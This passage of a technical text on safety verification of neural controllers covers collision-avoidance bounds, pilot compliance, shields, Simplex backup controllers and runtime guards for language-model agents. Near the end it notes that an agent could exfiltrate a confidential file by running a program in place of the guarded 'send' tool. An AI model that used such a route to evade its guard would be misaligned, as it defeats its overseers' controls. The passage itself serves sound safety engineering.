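P(c) = max over a in A(c) of Σ pᵢ · max over c′ in Cᵢ of P(c′),

where pᵢ is the probability of outcome i, one combination of accelerations, and Cᵢ contains all the cells that this outcome can lead to from somewhere in c. The formula assumes the worst advisory and, for each outcome, the worst next cell. The accelerations of the pilot and the intruder remain random.

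Large cells make this bound useless. In a simplified version where the intruder initially descends at 90 feet per second, the first set of cells gave an upper bound of 1 on the collision probability, even 40 seconds before the aircraft would meet. The program lowered the bound to 0.0305 by splitting cells whose possible next cells had very different probabilities, and to 0.0268 by also splitting cells where the choice of advisory made a large difference.

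The full model took about 10 days on nine processor cores. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft would be within 500 feet horizontally, the probability of a near collision is below 0.0473 if both start in level flight and below 0.0605 from any state in the model. The highest bound is for a cell where both aircraft are descending fast and the intruder is about 660 feet below. In level flight, the bound is close to the estimates from 1,000 simulations per starting point, so most of the computed risk there comes from the assumed behaviour of the two aircraft rather than the division into cells.

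The study describes its response model as conservative. In one respect it is, because a pilot who accelerates the wrong way in one second out of five is worse than the usual assumption of steady compliance. But the errors in different seconds are independent, so they tend to cancel out. The average acceleration after the climb advisory is

0.5 · g/3 + 0.3 · g/2 − 0.2 · g/3 = g/4,

which is the minimum that Jeannin and colleagues assume. A pilot who misreads the advisory and keeps flying the wrong way for 10 seconds has a probability of 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. If one pilot in five misread the advisory and never noticed, the probability would be 0.2. The response is also quick, since the pilot follows each advisory after a single second.

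The verifier can represent persistent errors by adding the pilot's type to the state, fixing it at the start of the encounter, and hiding it from the network. Suppose 10 per cent of pilots never respond, and the bound is 0.3 for them and 0.05 for the others. The overall bound is then 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.075.

### How pilots respond in practice

*The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs* (Michalski and Drozdowski, 2022) compares these assumptions with radar recordings of 1,176 first advisories from 12 months of flights over the busiest part of Europe. It uses the same standard pilot model as Jeannin and colleagues, in which the pilot responds within 5 seconds and accelerates at g/4. From level flight, this pilot needs another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute, so even a perfect response is not quite complete after 8 seconds.

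In *What's Going On Up There?*, Drozdowski and Michalski classify only 38 per cent of the advisories as followed. In 58 per cent of cases, the crew did not follow the advisory or flew in the opposite direction. Compliance was much higher 12 seconds after the advisory, but crews still flew almost a third of the advisories incorrectly.

Accounts of the study differ on how often crews flew the wrong way. The controllers' federation IFATCA reports 34 per cent in *TCAS Needs Your Help!*, while FlightGlobal reports up to 22 per cent for advisories to climb or descend. The difference may come from the scoring, since Michalski and Drozdowski used two methods and only one allows for reaction time and the aircraft's vertical speed when the advisory begins. Both figures far exceed the random-error model's prediction. In that model, an aircraft that starts level and keeps receiving the climb advisory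 is descending after 8 seconds in about 2 per cent of cases. The comparison is rough, because some of the recorded aircraft may already have been moving the wrong way when the advisory came.

The radar tracker updated only every 4 seconds, so the exact reaction times are unknown, and the study did not investigate why crews deviated. *TCAS RA Not Followed*, a summary of a survey of 3,800 pilots, reports that 15 per cent of advisories were not followed, mainly because the crew could see the other aircraft, and that responses in the opposite direction made up 6 per cent. Pilots may underreport their own mistakes, which could explain part of the gap between the survey and the radar data.

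The proof by Jeannin and colleagues covers only pilots who respond as assumed, and these measurements show that pilots in service often don't. This doesn't refute the proof, but a team that wants to apply it to real flights has to change how pilots respond or find out what happens when they don't comply.

### The operator as fallback

Sometimes the operator is supposed to make the system safer by taking over when the policy fails. The definition of T^(π,O) cannot represent this benefit because it only adds steps, and adding steps never makes an unsafe system safe. To rely on the operator as a fallback, the verifier has to assume that the operator must act, and delete the steps the machine would take if the operator did not.

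Such an assumption needs a time limit. Suppose the cart's policy fails and picks "go" wherever it can. An alarm calls the operator, who presses "back" after k more steps and keeps pressing it. The cart can cover 2 positions per step in the meantime, so an alarm at position x is early enough only if

x + 2k ≤ 4.

An operator who needs one step must receive the alarm at position 2 or earlier, and one who needs two steps must receive it at position 0. If the operator needs three steps, no alarm is early enough. The team would then have to slow the cart down, stop it during the handover or do without the fallback.

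The operator of a real machine has to notice the alarm, choose an action and carry it out within the available time. The standard pilot, who is already at the controls and has been told what to do, needs about 8 seconds to get from the advisory to a steady climb. Someone who supervises several machines and first has to work out what is wrong will probably need longer.

Averages are of little use because a proof needs a time limit that every response meets. No such limit is apparent in the radar data. Even a system that allowed 12 seconds would have had to handle wrong responses to almost a third of the advisories. A person may also be asleep, unconscious or out of the room, in which case no time limit is long enough.

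The model should therefore include a run in which nobody responds. The designer has to decide what the machine does in that run, much as they decide what it does when the policy picks an unavailable action. If the cart brakes and holds its position while it waits, it is safe without any response. An aircraft cannot stop and wait in the air, so it needs an automatic manoeuvre.

### Automatic ground-collision avoidance

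Fighter aircraft have such a manoeuvre for when the pilot is about to fly into the ground. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* (Whitcomb, Processor and colleagues, 2011) explains that most earlier systems only warned the pilot, who then had to act. Auto GCAS can fly the aircraft out of danger itself and then return control to the pilot.

Auto GCAS predicts the aircraft's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. According to Air Combat Command, part of the US Air Force, it first prompts the pilot when a crash is likely. If the pilot does nothing, an autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and starts a climb at 5 g. The system so has a defined response for an unresponsive operator. Thuloweit, in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, reports that a trainee lost consciousness in an F-16 under high acceleration and survived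 because the system flew the recovery.

Auto GCAS leaves the pilot as much freedom as possible. Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* lists its requirements in order of priority: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. The second requirement allows the pilot to fly low-level missions and close formations without interruption, so the system has to wait until a recovery is necessary. The later it acts, the less room there is for errors in the map or the predicted path.

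The pilot can also override the system, as Defence Blog notes. If the operator model allows the override in every state, safety can't be proved, because the pilot could cancel every recovery and fly into the ground. A proof would have to assume that the pilot doesn't override a necessary recovery. This is a much weaker assumption than assuming the pilot will react in time, since an unconscious or distracted pilot satisfies it by doing nothing. It can still fail if a disoriented pilot trusts their own sense of direction over the system and cancels the recovery.

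The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits the system with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014, and Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* counts 13 pilots and 12 aircraft. Neither page gives a date for its count, so the higher number may be more recent. The counts are good evidence that an automatic fallback can work where a warning would not have. They are not enough to calculate a failure rate, because they leave out crashes the system did not prevent and recoveries it started unnecessarily.

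### Compliance or full authority

The choice of operator model often determines whether the policy is found safe. Models range from a trained operator who always complies within a fixed time to one who may take any action the controls allow.

The main argument for assuming compliance is that safety often can't be proved without it. An operator who can press "go" anywhere makes every cart policy unsafe, and a pilot with full control of an aircraft can fly it into another one. Finding these systems unsafe therefore gives no information about the policy. With a compliant pilot, the verifier can find bad advice, such as an advisory Jeannin and colleagues found that turned a miss into a near collision.

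Training can also make the assumption more accurate. Pritchett and Fleming (2013), in *Pilot compliance to TCAS resolution advisories*, found full compliance in 68 per cent of their experimental runs. They report that a training programme was effective and that changes to the traffic display had no significant effect. Michalski and Drozdowski found that airline pilots generally complied better than crews of cargo, military and business aircraft. Neither result comes close to the complete compliance that a proof requires.

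Automation is another way to improve compliance. Airbus offers a function that helps crews fly advisories correctly. In experiments by Pritchett and Fleming, automated flying of the advisories increased full compliance overall but greatly reduced compliance with "crossing climbs", in which the aircraft climbs through the other aircraft's altitude. Before assuming that such a function improves compliance, a team should therefore measure compliance separately for each kind of advisory.

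An operator may also have good reasons not to comply. Pilots can see traffic that the sensors measure inaccurately, and they receive instructions from other people. Jeannin and colleagues attribute the 2002 collision over Überlingen to conflicting advice from TCAS and air traffic control. A model cannot represent such conflicts if the policy is the operator's only source of instructions.

It makes sense to give the operator full authority at first and narrow it only where the proof fails. For the cart's usual policy, the solver returns "go" at position 3 or 4 as the operator action that leads to an unsafe state. Every other action at positions 0 to 4 can stay in the model. Genin, Papusha and colleagues make a similar distinction for a simplified aircraft encounter in *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*. In "safeable" states, any current action still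 allows a safe continuation, whereas "critical" states require the right action immediately. Only 185,000 of the 23.2 million cells in their model were critical.

This shows the team where compliance matters, but the policy must still choose safe actions there. Genin and colleagues could verify only 21,400 of the critical cells for their network, and over 90 per cent of the rest contained a counterexample. In those cells, even an operator who follows every command may not be safe.

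The strongest way to justify a narrower operator model is to change the controls. If an interlock disables the cart's "go" button from position 3 onwards, the operator can no longer take the dangerous action, and the proof holds even for untrained or careless operators. Where an interlock would stop people from handling emergencies that the model omits, the team has to rely on training and procedures. The team should state the required response as a condition of the proof, including the states in which it applies and the time allowed, so that others can compare it with how operators behave.

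## Restricting the actions with a shield

A policy can still be usable after it fails verification or the verifier runs out of time, as long as something stops its dangerous actions. A shield sits between the policy and the machine, compares each action with a list of permitted actions for the current state, and blocks or replaces any action not on the list. The verifier then has to prove a property of the list instead of the network, so the network's size and quality no longer affect the proof.

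Bloem and others proposed shields in 2015 for systems that react continuously to inputs. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied shields to reinforcement learning, where they also protect the machine during training, while the policy is still trying out actions.

### Computing the safe set

It is not enough to permit every action that avoids the unsafe states on the next step. In an example by Alshiekh and colleagues, a car heading for a cliff has to slow down long before it reaches the edge. The algorithm therefore looks for a set W of states in which the right actions can keep the system forever:

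1. Start with W as the set of all states that do not meet the unsafe condition φ_U.
2. Remove every state in which no applicable action keeps all its outcomes inside W.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.
4. In each remaining state, permit the applicable actions whose outcomes all lie in W.

Written as a formula, the permitted actions in a state s of W are

A(s) = {l ∈ app(s) | s′ ∈ W for every step (s, l, s′) in T}.

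The algorithm ends because each repetition except the last removes at least one state from W. It must test whether each action is applicable. Without this test, it would permit impossible actions everywhere, because an action without any step has no outcome outside W. The algorithm also removes any state with no applicable action. If the machine can safely stop in such a state, the modeller should add a step from that state to itself.

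For the cart, W starts as the positions 0 to 4. From each of these positions, "back" keeps the cart in W, so the algorithm removes none of them. "Go" keeps the cart in W from 0, 1 and 2, but from 3 it can lead to 5. The table shows how the result changes if "back" can also slip forward.

| Where "back" can slip 1 position forward | Safe set | "Go" permitted at |
| --- | --- | --- |
| nowhere | 0 to 4 | 0, 1, 2 |
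| at 4 | 0 to 3 | 0, 1 |
| at 3 and 4 | 0 to 2 | 0 |
| everywhere | empty | nowhere |

In the second row, the algorithm removes position 4 because both actions can now lead from there onto the broken rails. "Go" at position 2 can end at 4, so the shield has to block it too. In the third row, the algorithm removes position 4 first, then position 3 in the next round because both actions at 3 can lead to 4.

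If no run gets stuck, Schmalz and Jain call a state unsafe when it satisfies φ_U or the algorithm removes it. Alshiekh and colleagues describe the same computation as a game in which the system picks the actions and the environment picks the outcomes. W is the system's winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid the unsafe states whatever the environment does.

Their main example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must neither overflow nor run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, up to 1 litre per second flows out, and the valve must keep each setting for at least three seconds. The shield's states therefore include both the water level and the time since the valve last changed. The shield prevents the valve from opening when the level is above 93 litres, because three seconds at 2 litres per second could raise it from 94 to 100. The resulting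 game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

### Why any policy is safe behind the shield

For every state s in W, A(s) contains at least one action, because the algorithm would otherwise have removed s. The shield allows only actions from A(s), and all their outcomes lie in W. A machine that starts in W therefore stays in W, which contains no unsafe state. This guarantee does not depend on how the policy chooses its actions, so it covers policies that have memory, act at random or are still learning. It also follows because removing steps preserves safety, and a policy behind the shield can only remove steps from a system that is already safe. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) states this guarantee for labelled transition systems like the ones used here.

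The guarantee has three conditions:

- The model contains every outcome that a permitted action can have in a state of W.
- The machine starts in W.
- The shield acts on every command, and nothing changes the command afterwards.

An operator's button wired directly to the motor breaks the last condition, and so does a delay between the shield and the motor. The shield also has to allow for sensor errors, just as a proof about a policy does. If the cart's position sensor can be off by 1, the shield must block "go" except at readings 0 and 1.

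A shield's construction determines how it behaves once an observation contradicts the model. Alshiekh and colleagues count any observation that the model excludes as a win for the system, because the shield only has to work in environments that fit the model. After such an observation, their shield permits every action. This is consistent with their theorem but a poor choice for a real machine, which should raise an alarm and fall back on a cautious action.

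A shield of this kind never interferes with a policy that is already safe in the model, as long as the policy does not stall. The algorithm never removes a state that such a policy can reach, because the policy's action there leads only to states it can also reach. The shield permits these actions for the same reason. One example is the cart policy that picks "back" at 0 and "go" everywhere else. The shield would block "go" at 3, but a cart that starts at 0 never reaches 3.

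The drawback is that the algorithm has to process the full transition system, including states that the policy would never visit. The full system may not fit in memory even when the system restricted to the policy's actions does. To reduce the number of states, the modeller can leave out everything that does not affect safety. For instance, the energy used by the water tank's heater depends on the water level. The policy has to learn to save energy, but energy use does not affect safety, so the shield's model can omit it.

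### Masking actions or replacing them

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. With masking, it passes the list of permitted actions to the policy, which picks the one with the largest output. This works like applicability filtering, except that the list also leaves out dangerous actions. With replacement, the policy chooses freely, and the shield substitutes a permitted action if the chosen one is not permitted.

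Both versions give the same safety guarantee, because only permitted actions reach the machine. They also produce the same runs if the shield always substitutes the permitted action that the network rates highest. But replacement also works for a finished controller that outputs only its chosen action. The substitute may then be a fixed action such as braking, as long as A(s) contains it in every state where the shield might need it.

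The choice between masking and replacement matters more during training. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) points out that masking requires a training algorithm that supports it, whereas replacement works with any algorithm but can bias what the policy learns. Suppose the cart's policy picks "go" at 3 and the shield carries out "back" instead. The training algorithm can penalize the policy for "go", or it can credit "go" with the reward that "back" earned. According to Alshiekh and colleagues, the trained policy may contain unsafe choices in both cases, so the shield has to stay on after training. It also has to stay on after training with masking, because nothing in that training teaches the network to give a low score to an action it could never try.

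In their experiments, shielded policies performed at least as well as unshielded ones and often learned faster. A simulated car without a shield was still hitting walls at the end of training, while the shielded car never hit one. In one grid world, the only policy that found the best route was one that gave the shield three ranked actions and was not punished for blocked ones. In the video game Seaquest, the shield enforced two rules about when a submarine must surface and had no effect on the score.

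### Shields that tolerate some risk

An absolute shield treats every possible outcome alike, however unlikely. If "back" moves the cart forward once in a million moves at every position, the cart's safe set is empty and the shield permits no actions. When the model includes probabilities, a shield can instead permit actions that carry a small risk.

Let V(s) be the lowest probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from s that any policy can achieve. The risk of action a in state s is then

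r(s, a) = Σ P(s, a, s′) · V(s′),

where the sum runs over all next states s′. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018) introduced the δ-shield, which permits an action if it is nearly as safe as the safest one. In one common form, the condition is δ · r(s, a) ≤ V(s), so δ = 0.5 permits up to twice the lowest possible risk. Pranger and Könighofer use a fixed threshold and permit an action if r(s, a) ≤ δ.

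Neither rule limits the risk of a whole run, because r(s, a) assumes that the policy behaves as safely as possible after the action. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) gives an example with three stages. In each of the first two, the machine can choose a fast action that causes a crash with probability 0.1 or a slow one that does not cause a crash. In the last stage, it crashes with probability 0.1 whatever it does. The risk of the fast action is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19 in each of the first two stages, so a shield with a threshold of 0.2 always permits it. A policy that takes the fast action twice crashes with probability 1 − 0.9³ = 0.271.

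Pranger and Könighofer write that their shields provably enforce the threshold. Under their definition of risk, this holds for a single action followed by the safest possible behaviour, but it holds for whole runs only if the threshold is 0 and risk is calculated over an unlimited time horizon.

In the three-stage example, a better shield would permit the fast action in the second stage only if the machine had been slow in the first, which requires memory. Heck and colleagues prove that, for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, some models have no shield, even with memory, that both keeps every policy within the bound and leaves every safe policy unchanged.

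The proof uses a machine that goes left or right with equal probability. On each side, the policy chooses between a harmless action and one that always leads to disaster, and the probability of disaster must be at most 0.5. A policy that chooses the disastrous action on only one side meets this bound, but a policy that chooses it on both sides always ends in disaster. When the policy picks the disastrous action on one side, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other. If the shield allows the action on both sides, a policy that always picks it exceeds the bound, but if the shield blocks the action on either side, it interferes with a safe policy.

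Heck and colleagues therefore propose several compromises. Their optimistic shield assumes the safest behaviour on all the paths the run did not take, so it never blocks a safe policy but may exceed the bound. Their pessimistic shield assumes the worst behaviour on those paths, which guarantees the bound, but in the experiments it was as restrictive as an absolute shield.

A third type is built from logs of what the policy tends to do. The program starts with only the safest actions and goes through the logged decisions one by one. It adds a decision to the shield if even the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows stays within the bound. The order matters because an early decision can use up risk that a more useful later one needs. The shield can also learn during operation if it changes only between runs. In the example with left and right, a shield that changed during a run would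 permit disaster on the left in some runs and on the right in others, making disaster certain overall.

The table shows results for agents that ignore safety. Each cell gives the probability of reaching an unsafe state, followed by the share of the agent's choices that the shield left unchanged. The δ-shield variant limits how much risk an action adds.

| Task and bound | Absolute shield | δ-shield | Shield built from logs |
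| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Corridor, 0.1 | 0; 2% | 0; 2% | 0.100; 20% |
| Power management, 0.01 | 0; 77% | 0.479; 100% | 0.010; 79% |
| Drone delivery, 0.05 | 0; 21% | 0.001; 21% | 0.050; 26% |
| Drone delivery, 0.2 | 0; 21% | 0.240; 100% | 0.200; 66% |

The δ-shield often permitted either everything or barely more than the absolute shield. In some other cases, it happened to stay within the bound while permitting more than the shield built from logs, but a user could not have relied on that. Most shields built from logs came close to their final permissiveness after about 40,000 logged decisions, and they answered more than 1,500 queries per second. The largest model had about 87,000 states.

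### Shields for unknown probabilities

All these shields need the model's transition probabilities to be correct. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) allows for errors in these probabilities. For each state and action, the method samples next states and uses them to compute an interval for each transition probability. The shield must then keep the risk below a bound p for every combination of probabilities within the intervals.

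It does so with a budget, which is the probability of an accident that the policy is still allowed. The budget starts at p. With each action, the policy must declare a budget for every possible next state. Each budget must be at least the lowest risk achievable from that state, and an unsafe state needs a budget of 1. The shield permits the choice if the expected next budget, under the worst probabilities in the intervals, does not exceed the current one. This keeps the risk of the whole run below p.

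In the three-stage example with known probabilities, the machine starts with a budget of 0.2. If it takes the fast action, the crash needs a budget of 1, so the budget v for the second stage has to satisfy

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × v ≤ 0.2.

This leaves v at about 0.11. The fast action in the second stage requires 0.19, so the shield blocks it. After a slow first stage, v is still 0.2, so the shield permits the fast action.

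The budget also avoids the problem with left and right. Before the machine turns, the policy must divide its budget of 0.5, for example into 1 for the left and 0 for the right. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues can therefore prove that every policy that follows the shield is safe and, under further conditions, that the shield permits policies that perform as well as any safe one. This does not contradict the impossibility proof by Heck and colleagues, which concerns shields that use only past events and the policy's current choice.

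Their theorem for an unknown system says that if the true probabilities lie in the computed intervals, every policy that follows the shield keeps the risk of an accident at or below p. The theorem assumes that:

- the safety-relevant part of the system has finitely many states,
- some policy can stay within p even under the worst probabilities in the intervals.

The intervals contain the true probabilities only with a chosen confidence, such as 95 per cent. To construct them, the team needs samples for every state and action. It must also know either which transitions are possible or a minimum probability for every possible transition. Without this knowledge, no number of samples can rule out a transition that has not occurred.

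The number of samples limits how small a risk the method can certify. Suppose a model has 1,000 possible transitions and the team wants 95 per cent confidence that all the intervals are correct. A transition that never occurs in 10,000 samples may still have a probability of about 0.001. To lower that limit to one in a million, the team would need more than 10 million samples for that state and action.

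Hamel-De le Court and colleagues tested the method on two versions each of a media-streaming task, a grid world and Pac-Man, with up to 20,000 samples per state and action. Their shields met the required safety bound in every setting where a shield could be built. In a slippery version of Pac-Man, small samples gave intervals too wide for any shield to meet the bound. A shield that used the observed frequencies as probabilities often earned more reward but frequently broke the bound when there were few samples.

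Each evaluation covered only 15 episodes, so the theorem is better evidence of safety than the measurements. The samples also came from a simulator, so the confidence level applies only to the simulator's probabilities.

### Software for building shields

Until recently, users had to connect shields to their training programs by hand. The TempestPy library by Pranger and Könighofer does this for programs that use Gymnasium, a standard Python interface for reinforcement learning. The user supplies a model, a safety property and a threshold. TempestPy computes the risk of every action in every state once, before training, and then masks or replaces actions.

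The user must also write a function that translates each observation into a state of the model. The safety guarantee depends on this function, because an error in it makes the shield look up the wrong state. For MiniGridSafe, a collection of small grid worlds, the software generates the model automatically and no translation is necessary. If a grid world contains other agents, the shield can assume that they act as harmfully as possible.

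When no action meets the threshold, TempestPy's masking shield permits the actions with the lowest risk, so the machine keeps running even though its actions no longer meet the threshold. In *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) call a state dangerous if no action meets the threshold, critical if only some do, and safe if all do. For the cart whose "back" can slip from 4 to 5, with a threshold of 0, positions 0 and 1 are safe, 2 and 3 are critical, and 4 is dangerous. Their method explains these categories to users with small decision trees, which might show that a state is critical because an obstacle is less than 10 metres away.

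A shield that counts only accidents within a fixed number of steps can let the machine reach a state where no action is certain to prevent a later accident, even with a threshold of 0. An example in the TempestPy paper uses a limit of 15 steps. With a limit of one step, the shield for the slipping cart permits "go" at 2, because neither 3 nor 4 is unsafe. From 4, however, no action is certain to keep the cart off the broken rails.

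Pranger and Könighofer tested the library on a slippery path beside lava and on a grid with a patrolling opponent. Agents without a shield had accidents throughout training. On the slippery path, shielded agents with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 had only a few. The library lists every state of the model individually, which limits it to small state spaces.

### Using the shield only where the policy may be unsafe

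A shield for a finite model can look up the permitted actions in a table. A shield for continuous inputs may have to solve logical constraints at every step, which can take much longer than running the network. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024) measured the slowdown in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, using Particle World, where an agent moves towards a target and must avoid obstacles. A shield with 1,000 logical formulas made the computation for an episode take 31 to 40 times as long, although it changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions.

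They therefore use verification to find where the policy needs no shield. Their method splits the network's input space into regions and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe. The solver Marabou checks each region estimated to be safe, and the method reclassifies the region as unsafe if Marabou finds a counterexample. Because there were about 60,000 unsafe regions on average, the method merges neighbouring ones. The merged regions may include some safe inputs but never leave out an unsafe one. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in a merged region.

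For the cart, the solver would look for positions in the safe set where the policy picks an action outside A(s). The usual policy never picks such an action, so it needs no shield. A policy that picks "go" at positions 0 to 3 and "back" at 4 needs a shield only at position 3.

The property that the solver checks must be the same rule that the shield applies. Suppose that "back" can slip at 4 and the solver checks only whether the next step ends on the broken rails. It would then classify "go" at 2 as safe and switch the shield off there, even though it is needed.

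Corsi and colleagues applied the method to the five best of more than 250 trained policies. None of the five had collided in 100 trials, but the solver found unsafe inputs for all of them. With verification, the shield was active for 29 to 45 per cent of the steps, and computation took 13 to 22 times as long as without a shield. The solver took 1.4 to 2.3 hours per policy.

On a second benchmark, a robot that navigates without a map, the shield was active for 1 to 62 per cent of the steps. Corsi and colleagues skipped the solver on this benchmark to save time and relied on the random samples. The results show how much computation the method can save, but they do not prove that the policy is safe where the shield is off.

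### Rules about past actions and guards for language-model agents

Some safety rules depend on past events, like the rule that the tank's valve must keep each setting for three seconds. In *Pure-Past Action Masking*, Varricchione, Alechina and colleagues (2024) write such rules as logical formulas about the past and mask every action whose formula forbids it. They prove that these masks can express the same constraints as shields, and that a policy trained with the masks can still learn any optimal behaviour that obeys the rules.

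Guards for language-model agents work in a similar way. These agents act by calling tools, for example to run a program, change a file or send a message, and a guard checks each call before it takes effect. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) describes a language for writing such checks as rules. Each rule has a triggering event, a condition to test and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user.

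Suppose a rule forbids an agent from calling the "send" tool after it has read a confidential file. The guard needs only one bit of memory, which records whether the agent has read one. If every call passes through the guard and the guard recognises every confidential file, the agent can never break this rule, whichever language model controls it. The proof needs no model of the outside world because the rule is only about the agent's calls.

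The guarantee does not ensure that the file's contents stay private, which is the purpose of the rule. The agent might run a program that uploads the file without calling "send". To rule this out, the guard would need a transition system that covers everything a program could do, and nobody has one for an agent with access to a general-purpose computer. Without it, the guard can't use the safe-set algorithm to calculate whether a harmless-looking call leads to a state from which harm is unavoidable.

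Looking ahead matters even for simple rules. Suppose an agent may create a temporary password but has to delete it within three calls. A guard that checks only the current call would let the agent create the password and require deletion only at the third call, which may be too late if deletion can fail. In a small model of the password tool, the safe-set algorithm would find that no later action guarantees deletion, and would block the password's creation.

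*Pro2Guard* (2025), by Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, groups an agent's situations into a limited number of states and uses recorded runs to estimate how likely the agent is to move from one state to another. It intervenes when the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state exceeds a threshold. The learned model is a Markov chain that describes what the recorded agent tended to do, whereas a shield needs a model of what each action could do, regardless of which agent chooses it. The estimated probabilities may no longer apply if a different language model, new instructions or the guard's own interventions change the agent's behaviour.

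## Switching to a verified backup controller

Building a shield requires working out, for each state, which actions are safe. It takes less analysis to pick one simple controller, prove that it keeps the machine safe when started from any state in a certain set, and switch to it before the machine leaves that set. Engineers call this the Simplex architecture. It consists of an unverified controller (here the neural one), a verified backup controller, and a monitor that switches between them.

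Engineers first used the Simplex architecture to test new controllers on safety-critical machines and to update controllers during operation (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025, *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*). Auto GCAS follows a similar pattern, with a pilot in place of the neural controller.

### The switching rule

The recoverable set R contains states from which the backup provably keeps the machine out of the unsafe states forever. We also assume that the backup never takes the machine out of R. This holds if R is the set of all states from which the backup is safe, because every state the backup can reach from that set is also in it.

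Suppose the cart's backup always picks "back". This never moves the cart forward, so R consists of positions 0 to 4. The monitor can't simply check whether the cart is in R now. At position 4 it is, but a single "go" takes it to 5 or 6, where the backup is too late. The rule therefore has to look ahead:

The neural controller may act only if every state that the machine can reach before the next check lies in R.

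The rule lets the neural controller act only if the machine will still be in R at the next check. Otherwise the backup acts and keeps the machine in R, so a machine that starts in R stays there.

If the monitor checks every step, it can test the command that the network has just proposed. It allows "go" at positions 0 to 2 and "back" everywhere in R. If it checks every second step, the second command isn't available at the time of the check, so the monitor has to use the worst case. Two moves can add 4, so it can allow the network any two commands only at position 0. This is the condition x + 2k ≤ 4 from the alarm that calls a human operator, except that k is now the number of steps for which the network keeps control.

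### Delays in sensing, computing and switching

The monitor also needs time to measure the state and work out its verdict, and the neural controller keeps acting in the meantime. Henzinger, Kueffner and Yu (2025), in *Formal Verification of Neural Certificates Done Dynamically*, prove how far ahead a monitor has to look. Suppose that it measures the state every ε seconds, finishes each check before the next measurement, and needs a safety horizon of h seconds for the fail-safe response. Each check must then cover the next

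2ε + h

seconds. The verdict on a measurement at time t may arrive as late as t + ε, and it stays in force until the next verdict, which may arrive as late as t + 2ε. If that verdict is a warning, the response takes another h seconds.

Henzinger and colleagues give the time needed to stop a vehicle as an example of h. If the monitor uses a recoverable set R, h only has to cover the time until the backup's commands take effect, because R already accounts for what happens after that.

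For the cart, suppose ε is one step and the backup takes over instantly. The monitor has to check two steps ahead, so the network is unrestricted only at position 0, even though the monitor runs at every step. If the backup needs another step to take over, the network is never unrestricted. A sensor error of up to e positions tightens the condition to x + e + 2k ≤ 4.

If a check doesn't finish in time, the monitor should treat it as failed and switch to the backup.

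### Finding the recoverable set

The backup is itself a policy, so the methods for verifying policies also apply to it, and its designers can keep it simple enough for those methods to work. In a finite model, the safe-set algorithm for shields computes R if the backup's choice is the only action allowed in each state.

For continuous states, a common method is to look for a barrier certificate. This is a function E with three properties:

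- E(s) > 0 in every unsafe state.
- E(s) ≤ 0 in every start state.
- E(s′) ≤ E(s) whenever the backup can take the machine from s to s′.

The states with E(s) ≤ 0 then form an inductive invariant, which serves as R. For the cart, E(x) = x − 4 is a barrier certificate, because "back" never increases x. Zhu and colleagues take E to be a polynomial with unknown coefficients and use an optimisation program to find coefficients that satisfy the three conditions.

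Control engineers often compute a region of attraction instead, which is the set of states from which a controller brings the machine back to a target state, such as a pendulum standing upright. The machine might pass through an unsafe state on the way, as when a robot hits a wall while returning to its path, so a region of attraction is not necessarily a recoverable set.

The monitor can also compute during operation which states the backup would pass through from the current state. This analysis only has to cover the current situation, so it can allow the neural controller more freedom than a set computed in advance. But Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, warn that it is hard to guarantee a small onboard computer will finish such computations in time.

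### Returning control to the neural controller

If the neural controller gets control back as soon as the switching rule allows, the two controllers may alternate rapidly. For example, if the network always picks "go", it drives the cart from 2 to 4, the backup returns it to 2, and the network drives it to 4 again. The cart stays safe because every switch follows the rule, but it makes no progress and its motor wears out sooner. In continuous systems, switching between two controllers can also cause growing oscillations, even if each controller is stable by itself.

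One remedy, called hysteresis, is to return control to the neural controller only in a smaller set well inside R, such as position 0 for the cart. Another is a dwell time, a minimum period for which the backup stays in control. With either remedy, the neural controller must still satisfy the switching rule when it takes over again.

Control may also never return to the neural policy, because "back" can leave the cart where it is every time. Ruling this out requires a separate proof that the backup reaches the smaller set.

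Some designs avoid abrupt switches by blending the two controllers' commands, with more weight on the backup near the edge of the safe region. Jäger and colleagues (2026) point out that blending is harder to prove safe because conflicting commands can cancel out. For example, if one controller steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, averaging their commands sends the vehicle straight into it.

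### Deriving the backup from the network

Designers don't have to write the backup by hand. The simple program that Zhu and colleagues derived from a pendulum network in 2019 is a backup of this kind, and its invariant is the recoverable set. Their synthesis method works as follows:

1. Take a linear formula for the control action and adjust its coefficients by random search until it resembles the network on simulated runs. Unsafe states incur a large penalty.
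2. Look for a polynomial barrier certificate for this program.
3. If there is none, shrink the region of start states around one sampled start state and try again.
4. Once a proof succeeds, store the program with its invariant, and repeat the search for any start states not yet covered.

The method produces a list of programs, each with a condition that determines when it applies. For a pendulum that must stay within 23 degrees of upright, it needed three programs. The method isn't guaranteed to finish, but it did on all 15 benchmarks, which had between 2 and 18 state variables.

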